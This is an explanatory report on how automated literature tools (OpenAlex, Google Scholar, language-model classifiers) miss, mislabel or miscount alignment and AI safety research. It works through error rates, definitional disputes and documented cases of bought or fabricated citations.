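# Failure modes of automated literature tools when used for alignment research

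## What literature tools do and how alignment research uses them

Automated literature tools are programs that find, sort, count and summarise scholarly work. An early example is the citation index. Eugene Garfield started the first one in 1963, with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations (Borrego and Urbano, *OpenAlex*, 2025). Today's tools include search engines such as Google Scholar, open databases such as OpenAlex, and AI agents that search the web and write a report with references. These tools often work in a chain, in which an agent queries a search engine, the search engine draws on a database, and the database takes its records from publishers and preprint servers. A literature pipeline is a chain of automated steps that finds, labels, ranks, summarises and cites scholarly work. An error early in the chain usually reaches the end.

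In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) define alignment research as work on developing machine intelligence so that it achieves desirable outcomes and avoids adverse ones. Their examples include inferring what people value from their preferences, preventing risks from optimisation that a model learns in training, and designing governance structures. They called the field's literature opaque and hard for newcomers to enter, and built prototype tools to search it, compare articles and summarise long ones. In automated alignment research, AI agents do some or all of the work. An agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR). If an AAR starts from a machine-written survey of the literature, any error in the survey is present before its first experiment.

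### How much of the research AI now does

The fullest public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. On research, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue.

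In one example from alignment research, agents built on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

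In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), reported that in August Claude led 26% of the work, up from 1% in March, collaborated on more than 90% of it and was fully autonomous in none. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The 26% figure therefore includes any mistakes the grading model made.

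The 26% also covers AI research of every kind, and the share for alignment research alone may be higher or lower. One hint that it is higher is that, according to Reuters, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, but 12% of the computing used for research that AI itself carried out. Outside checks are limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR is an independent evaluator and saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

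### One paper through the pipeline

Suppose a researcher writes a paper on weak models that supervise stronger ones. They post an early version on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site where many alignment researchers publish, and the full version on arXiv, a preprint server. The experiments use only small models, and eight of the 30 references are to forum posts and laboratory web pages. This hypothetical paper would be affected by real faults in literature databases.

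A literature tool first collects material, either by crawling web pages or by taking in metadata such as title, authors, date and references. OpenAlex draws on repositories, data from Microsoft's discontinued academic database, and Crossref and DataCite, which register permanent identifiers for publications. By Borrego and Urbano's count, it held 271.3 million works in November 2025, plus 192 million lower-quality records in an add-on. arXiv was among its ten largest sources, so the arXiv version is very probably included. The forum version probably isn't, because it has no registered identifier or repository copy. A relevant work that is missing from a tool's results is called an omission.

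Next, software parses the record. In OpenAlex, 40% of standard records have no abstract and 64% have no references. Some of the works without references cite nothing, but the software also drops references it should keep. Borrego and Urbano give the example of an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex kept five. One of the four it lost was a monograph that OpenAlex indexes. OpenAlex also discards every reference to a work it doesn't index, whereas the commercial databases Web of Science and Scopus keep such references as secondary entries. If OpenAlex lacks the forum posts and laboratory pages, the imaginary paper loses eight of its 30 references, and the people who wrote those posts get no credit for the citation.

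Parsing can also add references. Besançon and colleagues (2024), as described by Borrego and Urbano, examined three journals from a single publisher. At least 9% of the references in the metadata that the publisher had deposited with Crossref did not appear in the articles. Databases that draw on Crossref then counted these extra references.

The next step is matching, in which software decides which records describe the same work and which author profiles belong to the same person. The imaginary paper might end up with separate records for its preprint and a later conference version. OpenAlex has two records for one *Nature* article. The one it attributes to the medical database PubMed shows 66,550 citations, the one it attributes to *Nature* shows 3,729, and the journal's own website shows 3,473. A tool that used the PubMed record would report an inflated count, about 19 times the journal's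 figure. Authors can also have duplicate profiles. The economist Claudia Goldin, whom OpenAlex's homepage suggests as a sample search, has three.

Software then assigns each work a topic label, which is a subject category. OpenAlex uses a work's title, abstract, source and references to score it against a list of topics. The highest-scoring topic becomes the main one and determines the subfield, field and domain. Borrego and Urbano found an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China whose classification doesn't mention law. Because of this wrong label, a search limited to law cannot return the article, though a general search can. The imaginary paper could easily be assigned a general machine-learning topic, since most of its vocabulary comes from that field, and it would then be missing from any search that filters for AI safety.

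A search engine retrieves the records that match a query and ranks them, often by some mixture of textual similarity and citation count, so inflated counts push papers up and missing references push them down. If an agent reads only the first 20 results, a paper ranked sixtieth is omitted too, though a better query could still retrieve it.

A language model then summarises what the search returned. Suppose the summary omits that a paper tested its method on small models, and the finished report cites the paper as evidence that the method works on production systems. This citation is unsupported because the paper, though real and accurately referenced, does not contain the claim.

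Last, the model writes the reference list. If it copies an entry from the retrieved record, little can go wrong. If it generates the entry from patterns in its training data, it may produce a fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist. For example, it could invent *Weak Oversight at Scale*, with plausible authors and a plausible year. It could also attach another paper's genuine arXiv identifier to the invented title, which would make the reference chimeric, meaning a fabrication with real parts.

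These errors differ most in how a reader could catch them. Looking up the title exposes most fabricated references. An unsupported citation points to a real source, so the reader has to open it and compare it with the claim. Checking a second database or the publisher's page often reveals a wrong label or an inflated count. An omission is the hardest of the five to catch because it leaves nothing in the finished text to look up. The reader has to know the missing work already or search elsewhere.

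### The coverage gap

Some omissions come from bad queries or short result lists, and more searching fixes them. A coverage gap is relevant work that is missing from an index, so no search of that index can find it. Coverage gaps particularly affect alignment research because researchers have published so much of it outside journals and conferences.

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues gathered the field's writing into a collection of 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal or institutional websites, 582 wiki entries, 707 papers from arXiv and 372 full-length manuscripts published elsewhere. The website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, supplied 479 of the blog and website articles.

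The three-to-one ratio of forum articles to arXiv papers in these numbers is unreliable. The team suspected that its collection was missing arXiv papers, because their number fell steeply after 2019 while forum articles kept rising. A classifier trained on the papers already collected then picked out 4,621 papers from arXiv's AI section, more than twice the forum's total. Authors also cross-post or announce many blog posts and reports on the forum, so adding up the outlets counts some work twice.

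Even after these corrections, the writing outside arXiv ran to thousands of items and differed in subject from the writing on arXiv. Theoretical work, which Kirchner and colleagues define to include the conceptual foundations of alignment, the study of human values and AI governance, tended to appear on the forum, while applied work on agents and language models tended to appear on arXiv. A pipeline that searches only scholarly databases would therefore probably miss more theory than experiment, and a survey built on it would make the field look more empirical than it is. The counts are four years old, though, and the balance may have shifted.

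The size of the gap depends on the index. In *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses*, Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAlex with Scopus on data from late 2023 and could match only 37% of OpenAlex's works to a source that Scopus covers. Two of the five authors worked for the organisation behind OpenAlex. OpenAlex's breadth helps with alignment preprints, since it indexes arXiv on a large scale. It helps much less with forum posts and laboratory web pages that nobody has registered or deposited, because they have no obvious route into the index through Crossref, DataCite or a repository.

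Google Scholar has wider coverage. It automatically indexes full text from across the web, with less control over the quality of its sources. It has returned posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, but under the wrong titles, and it may well index some alignment posts just as unreliably. An author can fix this for a single piece of work by putting it on arXiv, where the scholarly indexes will include it.

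An agent that searches the open web can reach forum posts without an index, but it has little evidence of which posts experts have examined. MacKinlay and Riedel argue in *an alignment journal coming soon* that forums and preprint servers sacrifice quality certification for speed. They are founding a journal for foundational alignment research, which they say conferences commonly neglect, and they promise peer review and "citations, archival records, stable indexing". The journal could provide more evidence of expert review for new theoretical papers, but it would do little for older forum posts.

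### Precision, recall and base rate

Four numbers describe how well a tool picks out the relevant works in an index. In an example with invented counts, an index holds 10,000 papers, 200 of them on alignment, and a classifier flags the papers it scores as alignment research.

| | Alignment papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
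| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of alignment papers that the classifier flags, is 90% (180 of 200). The false-positive rate, the share of other papers that it wrongly flags, is 5% (490 of 9,800). Yet precision, the share of flagged papers that are about alignment, is only 27% (180 of 670). Counting every flagged paper as alignment research would therefore overstate the size of the field more than threefold.

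The cause is the base rate, the share of alignment papers in the whole index, which here is 2%. With so many other papers about, even a 5% error rate among them produces more false hits than there are true ones to find. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same classifier's precision would increase to 82% if the base rate were 20%. Precision measured on a collection rich in alignment papers therefore does not apply to a general collection, which matters for any census that uses a classifier to count safety papers at large conferences.

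In 2024 Bordignon checked how well OpenAlex identified publications from École des Ponts, a French engineering school. Borrego and Urbano report that OpenAlex retrieved 93% of the school's publications (its recall), but 24% of the documents it returned belonged to other institutions, so its precision was 76%. The wrongly included documents do more damage to a count of the school's output, but the missing 7% would matter more in a novelty check, which decides whether somebody has already published an idea, because a single missed paper can make an old idea look new.

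Most classifiers give each paper a score, and the user picks the cutoff. A higher cutoff usually raises precision and lowers recall. Kirchner and colleagues set theirs at 75% after skimming the relevant articles, and their forum write-up, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, calls this "a reasonable trade-off between false positives and false negatives". They tested whether the classifier could tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite. Its AUC of 0.75 means that it ranked a random alignment paper above a random cited one about three times in four. The AUC does not give the precision of the classifier's later selection of 4,621 papers from arXiv's AI section, because precision also depends on the cutoff and on how rare alignment papers were in that section.

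## Labelling and counting AI safety papers automatically

Researchers count topic labels to find out how fast AI safety is growing and which parts of it get little attention. Labelling errors can hide individual papers and, if there are many, distort the trends.

### OpenAlex's topics

OpenAlex built its list of topics by grouping works that often cite each other into 4,516 clusters and having a language model name each one. According to *When AI Classifies* (2026), a study of how databases classify research on public administration, OpenAlex gave the model the titles and abstracts of each cluster's 100 most representative papers. OpenAlex then placed every topic in one of 252 subfields, which belong to 26 fields and four domains.

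The resulting categories can be odd. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) lists topics in OpenAlex's AI subfield. One of them, "Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning", would suit a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Others include "Internet Traffic Analysis and Secure E-voting" and "Linguistic Studies and Language Acquisition". The imaginary paper on weak supervisors could plausibly be labelled "Machine Learning and Algorithms".

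The list also goes out of date. It had 4,516 topics in 2024, and OpenAlex has kept the same number. Papers from a research area that formed after the clustering have to go under an older topic. *When AI Classifies* makes the similar point that the system may miss work that crosses fields, particularly in new areas related to AI.

Assigning works to topics is a separate step with its own errors. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (Li, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAlex's performance report for the classifier in use at the time. The classifier's first choice was correct for 53% of works on average, and for 72% of works with complete records. The correct topic was among its top three 73% of the time.

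Those figures are now out of date, because OpenAlex replaced the classifier in October 2026. The OpenAlex help page *Topics* describes the new classifier as a version of the small language model Qwen3-8B, trained on 2 million works whose topics Claude Opus 5.5 had chosen. It uses a work's title, abstract and source but, unlike the old classifier, not its citations, so it can label new papers just as well as old ones.

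| Test | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic matches the AI judges' choice | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| Field matches the AI judges' choice | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| Field matches the category an arXiv author chose | 75% | 83% |

For the first two rows, two AI judges from different laboratories chose topics for random works using only the title and abstract. OpenAlex points out that this favours the new classifier, because the old one had learned to predict a work's citation cluster. The different target probably also explains much of why the old classifier scored 53% in the earlier report but 24.8% here.

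The arXiv comparison is fairer, since authors picked those categories themselves, and it shows a gain of only 8 percentage points. But it tests only the field, and most technical alignment papers belong to computer science, so a classifier could get the field right every time and still fail to separate alignment from the rest of machine learning. Agreement with the AI judges doesn't rule this out either. If a paper's relevance to safety only becomes clear in its fourth section, the judges and the classifier will probably agree on a label that leaves safety out.

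The old classifier did much better in a manual check. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of arXiv papers that drew on OpenAlex, found two errors in the topics of 20 randomly selected papers. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The result may also overstate the classifier's general accuracy, because accepting a reasonable label is easier than picking the same one out of 4,516, and arXiv papers have abstracts, which many other records lack.

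The new classifier attaches a probability to each label. For 64% of works that probability is at least 90%, and 94.5% of those labels are correct. If the 94.5% and 81.7% figures come from the same set of works, only about 59% of the remaining labels are correct. Anyone counting safety papers by topic could therefore check the papers with low-probability labels by hand.

A search by main topic can miss a relevant paper even when the topic is correct. Borrego and Urbano say the article about animal cruelty in China lacked a law label because law covers the regulation of almost every activity, and the system often labels the activity rather than the law. They checked in November 2025, so the new classifier may have relabelled that article, but each work still gets only one main topic and one main subfield. In alignment, a paper on whether a medical chatbot flatters its users could reasonably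 be classified under medicine, and a search limited to AI would then miss it. OpenAlex describes this as choosing precision over recall, and suggests searching all three of a work's topics to find some of the missed papers.

Labels can also go missing in bulk. In *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*, Augustyn (2026) told OpenAlex's user group that about 27% of documents in a February download had no topic, including over 32 million articles. Another user, Christos Petrou, replied that the gap began in October 2025, peaked in November and ended by January. At the peak, he said, perhaps more than 80% of papers lacked a topic. A count of safety papers by topic from that download would have shown a sharp fall in late 2025 caused by the missing labels. By mid-2026, about 12% of works had no topic, according to the August version of OpenAlex's *Topics*.

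The new classifier creates another break. Since matches with the AI judges rose from 24.8% to 81.7%, at least 57% of the works in that test must have changed their main topic. A trend line that uses old labels for one year and new labels for the next would mix real change with relabelling. OpenAlex has kept the old labels, frozen on 5 October 2026, so that earlier counts can be reproduced.

### A census of conference papers

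General databases are poorly suited to measuring one young field, so some researchers build a classifier for it. A 2026 census covered every paper accepted to the main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, from 2019 onwards. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, with a focus on frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

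The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. It then assigned each to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Labelled AI safety | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.33% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.71% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.66% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.53% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.15% |
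| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.07% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.34% |

The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This probably has little effect on the share, because the census team found similar shares at all three conferences. On these figures, safety's share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold in seven years.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest subdomain with 657 papers. Alignment training had 457, adversarial robustness 298, red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) 286, safeguards 199 and scalable oversight 164. Only nine papers were about control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. Five were about model organisms (models that researchers give a flaw in order to study it), and two were about AI welfare.

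Each paper gets only one subdomain, so the small counts depend heavily on how the model labels borderline papers. A paper on using a trusted model to catch a scheming one could count as control, monitoring (53 papers) or scheming and deception (34). If the model had labelled nine more such papers as control, the control figure would double. The census also carries a warning that accepted papers leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which together make up a large part of safety work. An automated researcher using the census to look for neglected problems could conclude that almost nobody works on control, when the work is under other labels or outside the census.

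The team acknowledges that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. It revised the prompt until the classifications seemed fair by its own criteria, then published the code, the rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper. It did not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, because it found that language models judged this poorly and thought people could disagree about it too.

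The team gives no error rate for the safety label. Its only numerical error estimate is for a different step, a search of the full texts for links to safety organisations, which missed about 10% of affiliations. A reader can check the 2,328 flagged papers for false positives, but would have to look through the other 53,466 to find safety papers that the model missed.

*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tests a similar method. A language model summarised each paper's title and abstract in a sentence and then classified the summary. On random samples that people had labelled, the method had 88% precision and 100% recall for papers on developing large language models, but 86% precision and only 73% recall for papers on chip design and fabrication. The census could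 well be fairly accurate, but performance varies too much between subjects to estimate its error rate from results on another subject.

### Correcting for misclassification

Even without a measured error rate, one can work out how much different errors would matter. Let *t* be the true share of safety papers, *r* the classifier's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The classifier flags a fraction *r* of the safety papers and a fraction *f* of the others, so the observed share is

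*p* = *rt* + *f*(1 − *t*).

Solving for the true share gives

*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. They call recall "sensitivity", and "specificity" is 1 − *f*, so their version reads:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the census used quite a good classifier, with an invented recall of 85% and false-positive rate of 0.3% in every year. For 2019, the observed share is 9 of 2,701, or 0.333%, and the corrected share is (0.333% − 0.3%) / 0.847, or about 0.04%. For 2026, the observed share is 999 of 11,979, or 8.34%, and the corrected share is about 9.5%. The correction would raise the reported growth from 25-fold to roughly 240-fold.

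Almost all of that change comes from 2019. With a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the classifier wrongly flags about eight of that year's 2,700 papers, so only one of the nine papers it flags is about safety. In 2026 the same rate produces about 33 false positives among 999 flagged papers. The higher base rate of safety papers would raise the classifier's precision from about 10% in 2019 to 97% in 2026.

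Smaller error rates also move the growth figure a good deal, while the 2026 share barely changes:

| False-positive rate | True share, 2019 | True share, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39% | 9.8% | 25-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 9.7% | 35-fold |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 9.6% | 61-fold |
| 0.3% | 0.04% | 9.5% | 242-fold |

Recall cancels out of the ratio in the last column if it is the same every year, but it may have changed. The census defined safety around frontier models and misalignment, and a 2019 paper on learning rewards from human feedback might not have used those terms. If recall was 50% in 2019 and 85% in 2026, with no false positives, growth would be only about 15-fold.

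The 240-fold figure is probably too high. The census team found that five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. If those five are genuine safety papers, at most four of the nine are false positives, and growth would be about 45-fold or less, assuming a constant false-positive rate. A link is weak evidence that a paper is about safety, since the list includes Google DeepMind and the Montreal institute Mila, which publish plenty of work on other subjects. Reading the nine abstracts would take a few minutes and show how many are false positives.

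A constant false-positive rate is doubtful. If the rate rose to 3% by 2026, the corrected share for that year would be about 6.5%, or 780 papers, and a third of the 999 flagged papers would be false positives.

The rate could rise like this without any change in the classifier. In 2019 relatively few conference papers dealt with language models, and most of the others were easy to rule out. By 2026 many more papers dealt with hallucination, preference tuning or agent reliability, and used much the same vocabulary as safety research. If the classifier wrongly flags 15% of these borderline papers and 0.1% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is 0.25% when 1% of the non-safety papers are borderline, and 3.1% when 20% are.

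A rising error rate would also affect another of the census's findings. The share of safety papers linked to a listed organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The team concludes that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. False positives would lower the share too, because unrelated papers seldom have such links, but they can't explain the whole fall. Even if a third of the 2026 papers were errors and none of those had a link, the share among the genuine papers would be only about 24%.

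### How the definition changes the count

The correction assumes that each paper has a true label, but people often disagree about which papers count as AI safety. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, had to write its own definition. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This includes alignment with human values, reward specification, monitoring and control, but also robustness, explainability, bias and some work on human-computer interaction.

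ETO deliberately made its definition broad. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that some people in the field have criticised extending the term "AI safety" beyond existential risk, while others have praised it. ETO would count a paper on racial bias in credit scoring as AI safety, whereas the conference census has a separate class for ethics and fairness.

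In other respects, ETO's definition is narrower than an alignment researcher might expect. It usually excludes research agendas and is less likely to include public policy research or papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. Much conceptual alignment work would therefore fall outside the definition, even when the database covers it. Kirchner and colleagues had instead classified by source, treating Alignment Forum articles as alignment research whatever form they took.

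An earlier brief from CSET used a more technical definition that covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be. CSET searched for clusters of papers linked by citations. Aiken and colleagues explain that clusters can pick up relevant papers that use unexpected words, but don't correspond neatly to subjects. Keyword searches are simpler, but take time to maintain and can go out of date.

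The number of safety papers in the conference census depends heavily on the definition used. The subdomains closest to CSET's three areas are adversarial robustness, interpretability and alignment training, which contain 1,412 of the 2,328 papers, or 61%. Adding red-teaming raises that to 73%. Someone interested only in misalignment might instead keep alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming and deception, agent foundations, control and model organisms, which contain 696 papers, or 30%. This changes the result more than any of the corrections above changed the 2026 share.

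People also disagree when they apply the same definition. ETO's *Documentation* reports that staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the ETO labels 75% of the time. ETO used the labelled articles to develop 83 rules, most of them based on keywords, text patterns or dates, and trained a classifier on the labels that the rules produced. The classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% against the human labels. A classifier can't do much better than this when the people labelling the articles disagree on a quarter of them.

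Unlike the census team, ETO measured its errors, but the figures are hard to apply to its published counts. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% over safety and non-safety articles. The figures are consistent only if about 31% of the test articles were about safety and the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others.

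That 13% cannot hold for AI research as a whole. ETO labels about 2% of AI articles as safety, and a classifier with a 13% false-positive rate would flag at least 13% of them. The rate is probably so high because ETO took many of its test articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, where even the non-safety papers resemble safety research. On ordinary AI papers the rate must be below about 2%, but its exact value greatly affects the estimated number of safety articles. A count of 45,000 corresponds to about 43,000 real ones if the rate is 0.5%, but only about 29,000 if it is 1%.

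ETO's count of AI safety articles has grown with each edition. *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The latest, *AI safety*, reports that 11,829 articles have American authors and that these make up 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024.

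The American counts in these two editions are hard to reconcile. American organisations had authors on 30% of the 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, but on only 11,829 from 2019 to 2024. The two periods share five years, so the total could fall only if 2018 had more American articles than 2024, which is unlikely given ETO's own figure of 66% American growth between 2019 and 2024. A change in the data is more likely. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of author affiliations. Anyone who compared the two editions directly would probably infer a false decline in American output.

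Other teams have drawn the boundary differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The keyword search excluded any safety paper that used none of the keywords before the language model was applied. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted "safety and reliability" papers within research on generative AI.

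| Count | Papers covered | Years | Labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference census | 55,794 at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety keywords only | 102,329 at 12 venues | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety and ethics | 102,329 at 12 venues | 2020–2025 | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI | 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |
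| ETO | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |

ETO has one of the broadest definitions but the lowest share, because it divides by all AI research, including work that would never appear at a leading conference. Similar totals can also mislead. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes 18 clusters of research on trustworthy AI with 29,858 articles over five years, close to the roughly 30,000 that ETO then counted for AI safety. The two definitions only partly overlap, so the similar totals are weak evidence that the methods found the same papers.

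Measured growth also depends on the definition. In the conference census, safety papers increased 14-fold between 2020 and 2024, from 26 to 370. Over the same years, Roytburg and Miller's combined count of safety and ethics papers rose less than fourfold, from 510 to 1,871. ETO's count roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. Broader definitions probably show slower growth because they include fairness, robustness and explainability, which already had large literatures when research on frontier models and misalignment was still rare at these conferences.

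## Google Scholar: bought citations and records of papers that do not exist

Literature tools count the citations each paper receives, and many use the counts to decide which papers to show first. Google Scholar is probably the most popular source of these counts. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, surveyed faculty at ten leading universities. Of the respondents who considered citations when hiring or promoting, more than 60% took them mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of about 30,000 people replied, so the exact share is uncertain.

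### How a citation gets counted

Google Scholar finds papers with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. According to Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, an author only has to put a PDF online with the title in large type, the authors' names below it and a section headed "References" or "Bibliography". The crawlers should find it within several weeks. Software then extracts the references, matches each one to a record and adds a citation to that record, without anyone entering or correcting the references by hand.

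This process does not require peer review, and the index includes preprints and technical reports, according to Google Scholar's *Search Help*. A reference in a PDF on somebody's homepage therefore adds as much to a citation count as a reference in *Nature*. The count also affects what people find, because citations are an important part of a work's rank in the search results, according to *Publisher Support*.

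Smarsly (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics*, tested how easily uploaded files can raise a citation count. Another researcher wrote two papers with help from a language model, citing 50 of Smarsly's publications in the first and 75 in the second, and put them on a web page without outside peer review. Google Scholar indexed each within three weeks. Smarsly's total rose by 60 after the first and by 86 after the second, so most of each increase came from these papers. Smarsly's h-index stayed at 27. An author's h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each, so extra citations raise it only if enough go to papers just below the threshold.

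### Buying 50 citations

Ibrahim and colleagues also invented an author and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news that cited only that author's work. They then tried to upload the papers to four sites. arXiv required an email address from a research institution or an endorsement from an existing user, and the invented author had neither. Authorea and OSF accepted the papers after two days, and ResearchGate accepted them immediately. Google Scholar then credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and listed the author as the 36th most cited researcher on fake news.

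The team next contacted a website that offered to boost researchers' citation counts. The seller charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. The team bought 50 and supplied ten of the invented author's papers to be cited. Four papers citing them were on Google Scholar after 33 days, and a fifth after 40. To reach 50 citations, each of the five must have cited all ten papers. In two of the five, the main text mentioned none of the works in the reference list. Four of the five appeared in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, although they discussed the politics of fake news.

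*Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) established that anyone can buy citations, but it gives much less evidence of how many people do. The team collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked for authors whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in a year. Among the 1,016 who met this and some other conditions, 114 had at least 18 of their works cited by a single paper. That is 0.007% of the profiles, but the filter would have missed anyone who bought citations gradually. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher estimate by Wren and Georgescu, that up to about 16% of more than 20,000 authors in PubMed may have manipulated reference lists to some degree. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between these figures, because the first covers only blatant cases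 and the second includes weak statistical signs.

Deleting the citing papers doesn't necessarily remove the citations. Authorea took down the invented author's papers two weeks after they went public, but Google Scholar kept counting their references. *Search Help* says that counts can fall when citing papers disappear from the web, but also that updates to existing records can take a year or longer, so some of the remaining citations may be out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that about 32% of the articles citing the five most suspicious authors in their data were no longer on the servers that had hosted them, and that Google Scholar still counted those citations.

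### What later investigations established

In April 2025 a seller on WhatsApp advertised 100 Google Scholar citations for $300. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) followed the advertisement to the profile of an apparent client, whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Many came from two fake journals that Google Scholar indexed through PhilPapers, a philosophy database. One of their articles, dated 2015, discussed ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. PhilPapers removed both journals within days of Richardson's post, but Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, had already cited some of their articles. Fake articles can therefore mislead a literature tool about a subject as well as about who is widely cited.

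Richardson thinks the operation served dozens of clients, possibly hundreds, but calls the analysis cursory. Switching to a more selective database wouldn't remove all the bought citations, because some irrelevant citations to the apparent client came from journals that Web of Science indexes, published by companies such as Elsevier and Springer Nature.

In a second case, an electrical engineer uploaded ten short documents to the preprint server TechRxiv in two days. Five of them had 37 references each, all to the engineer's own papers, as were nearly two-thirds of the references in the other five. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* reports that the engineer's citations rose from around 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024. If Google Scholar counted every reference in the five documents that cited only the engineer's work that year, they supplied 185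 of the 629. A researcher who complained to TechRxiv alleged that the uploads were a clear attempt at manipulation. The engineer didn't answer Retraction Watch's questions, and a year after the complaint the server's owner was still investigating.

David Robert Grimes, who investigates such cases for Retraction Watch, recalculated the engineer's h-index of 19. It fell to 13 without self-citations, to 12 without sources that had little or no peer review, and to 9 without either. Grimes counted conference proceedings among the sources with little or no peer review. In machine learning, where conferences are the main place to publish, the same correction would remove many genuine citations.

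The third case is harder to explain. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist, found that a paper citing her work was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes what they found next. The copy's six authors did not exist, and many of its references had nothing to do with its subject. Liebel then checked who else had cited a conference paper by the researcher who benefited most from those references. All but four of the paper's 91 citations came from preprint servers, and 15 of them were from fake articles on SSRN, which Elsevier owns. SSRN has since removed all 15 articles, at least 11 of them for confirmed plagiarism.

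Nobody has established who uploaded the articles. The researcher who benefited most and another whom the first copy cited often both deny involvement and say they asked for removals. Liebel and Baltes acknowledge that someone could run such a scheme to discredit a colleague. A suspicious citation record is therefore weak evidence against the researcher it belongs to.

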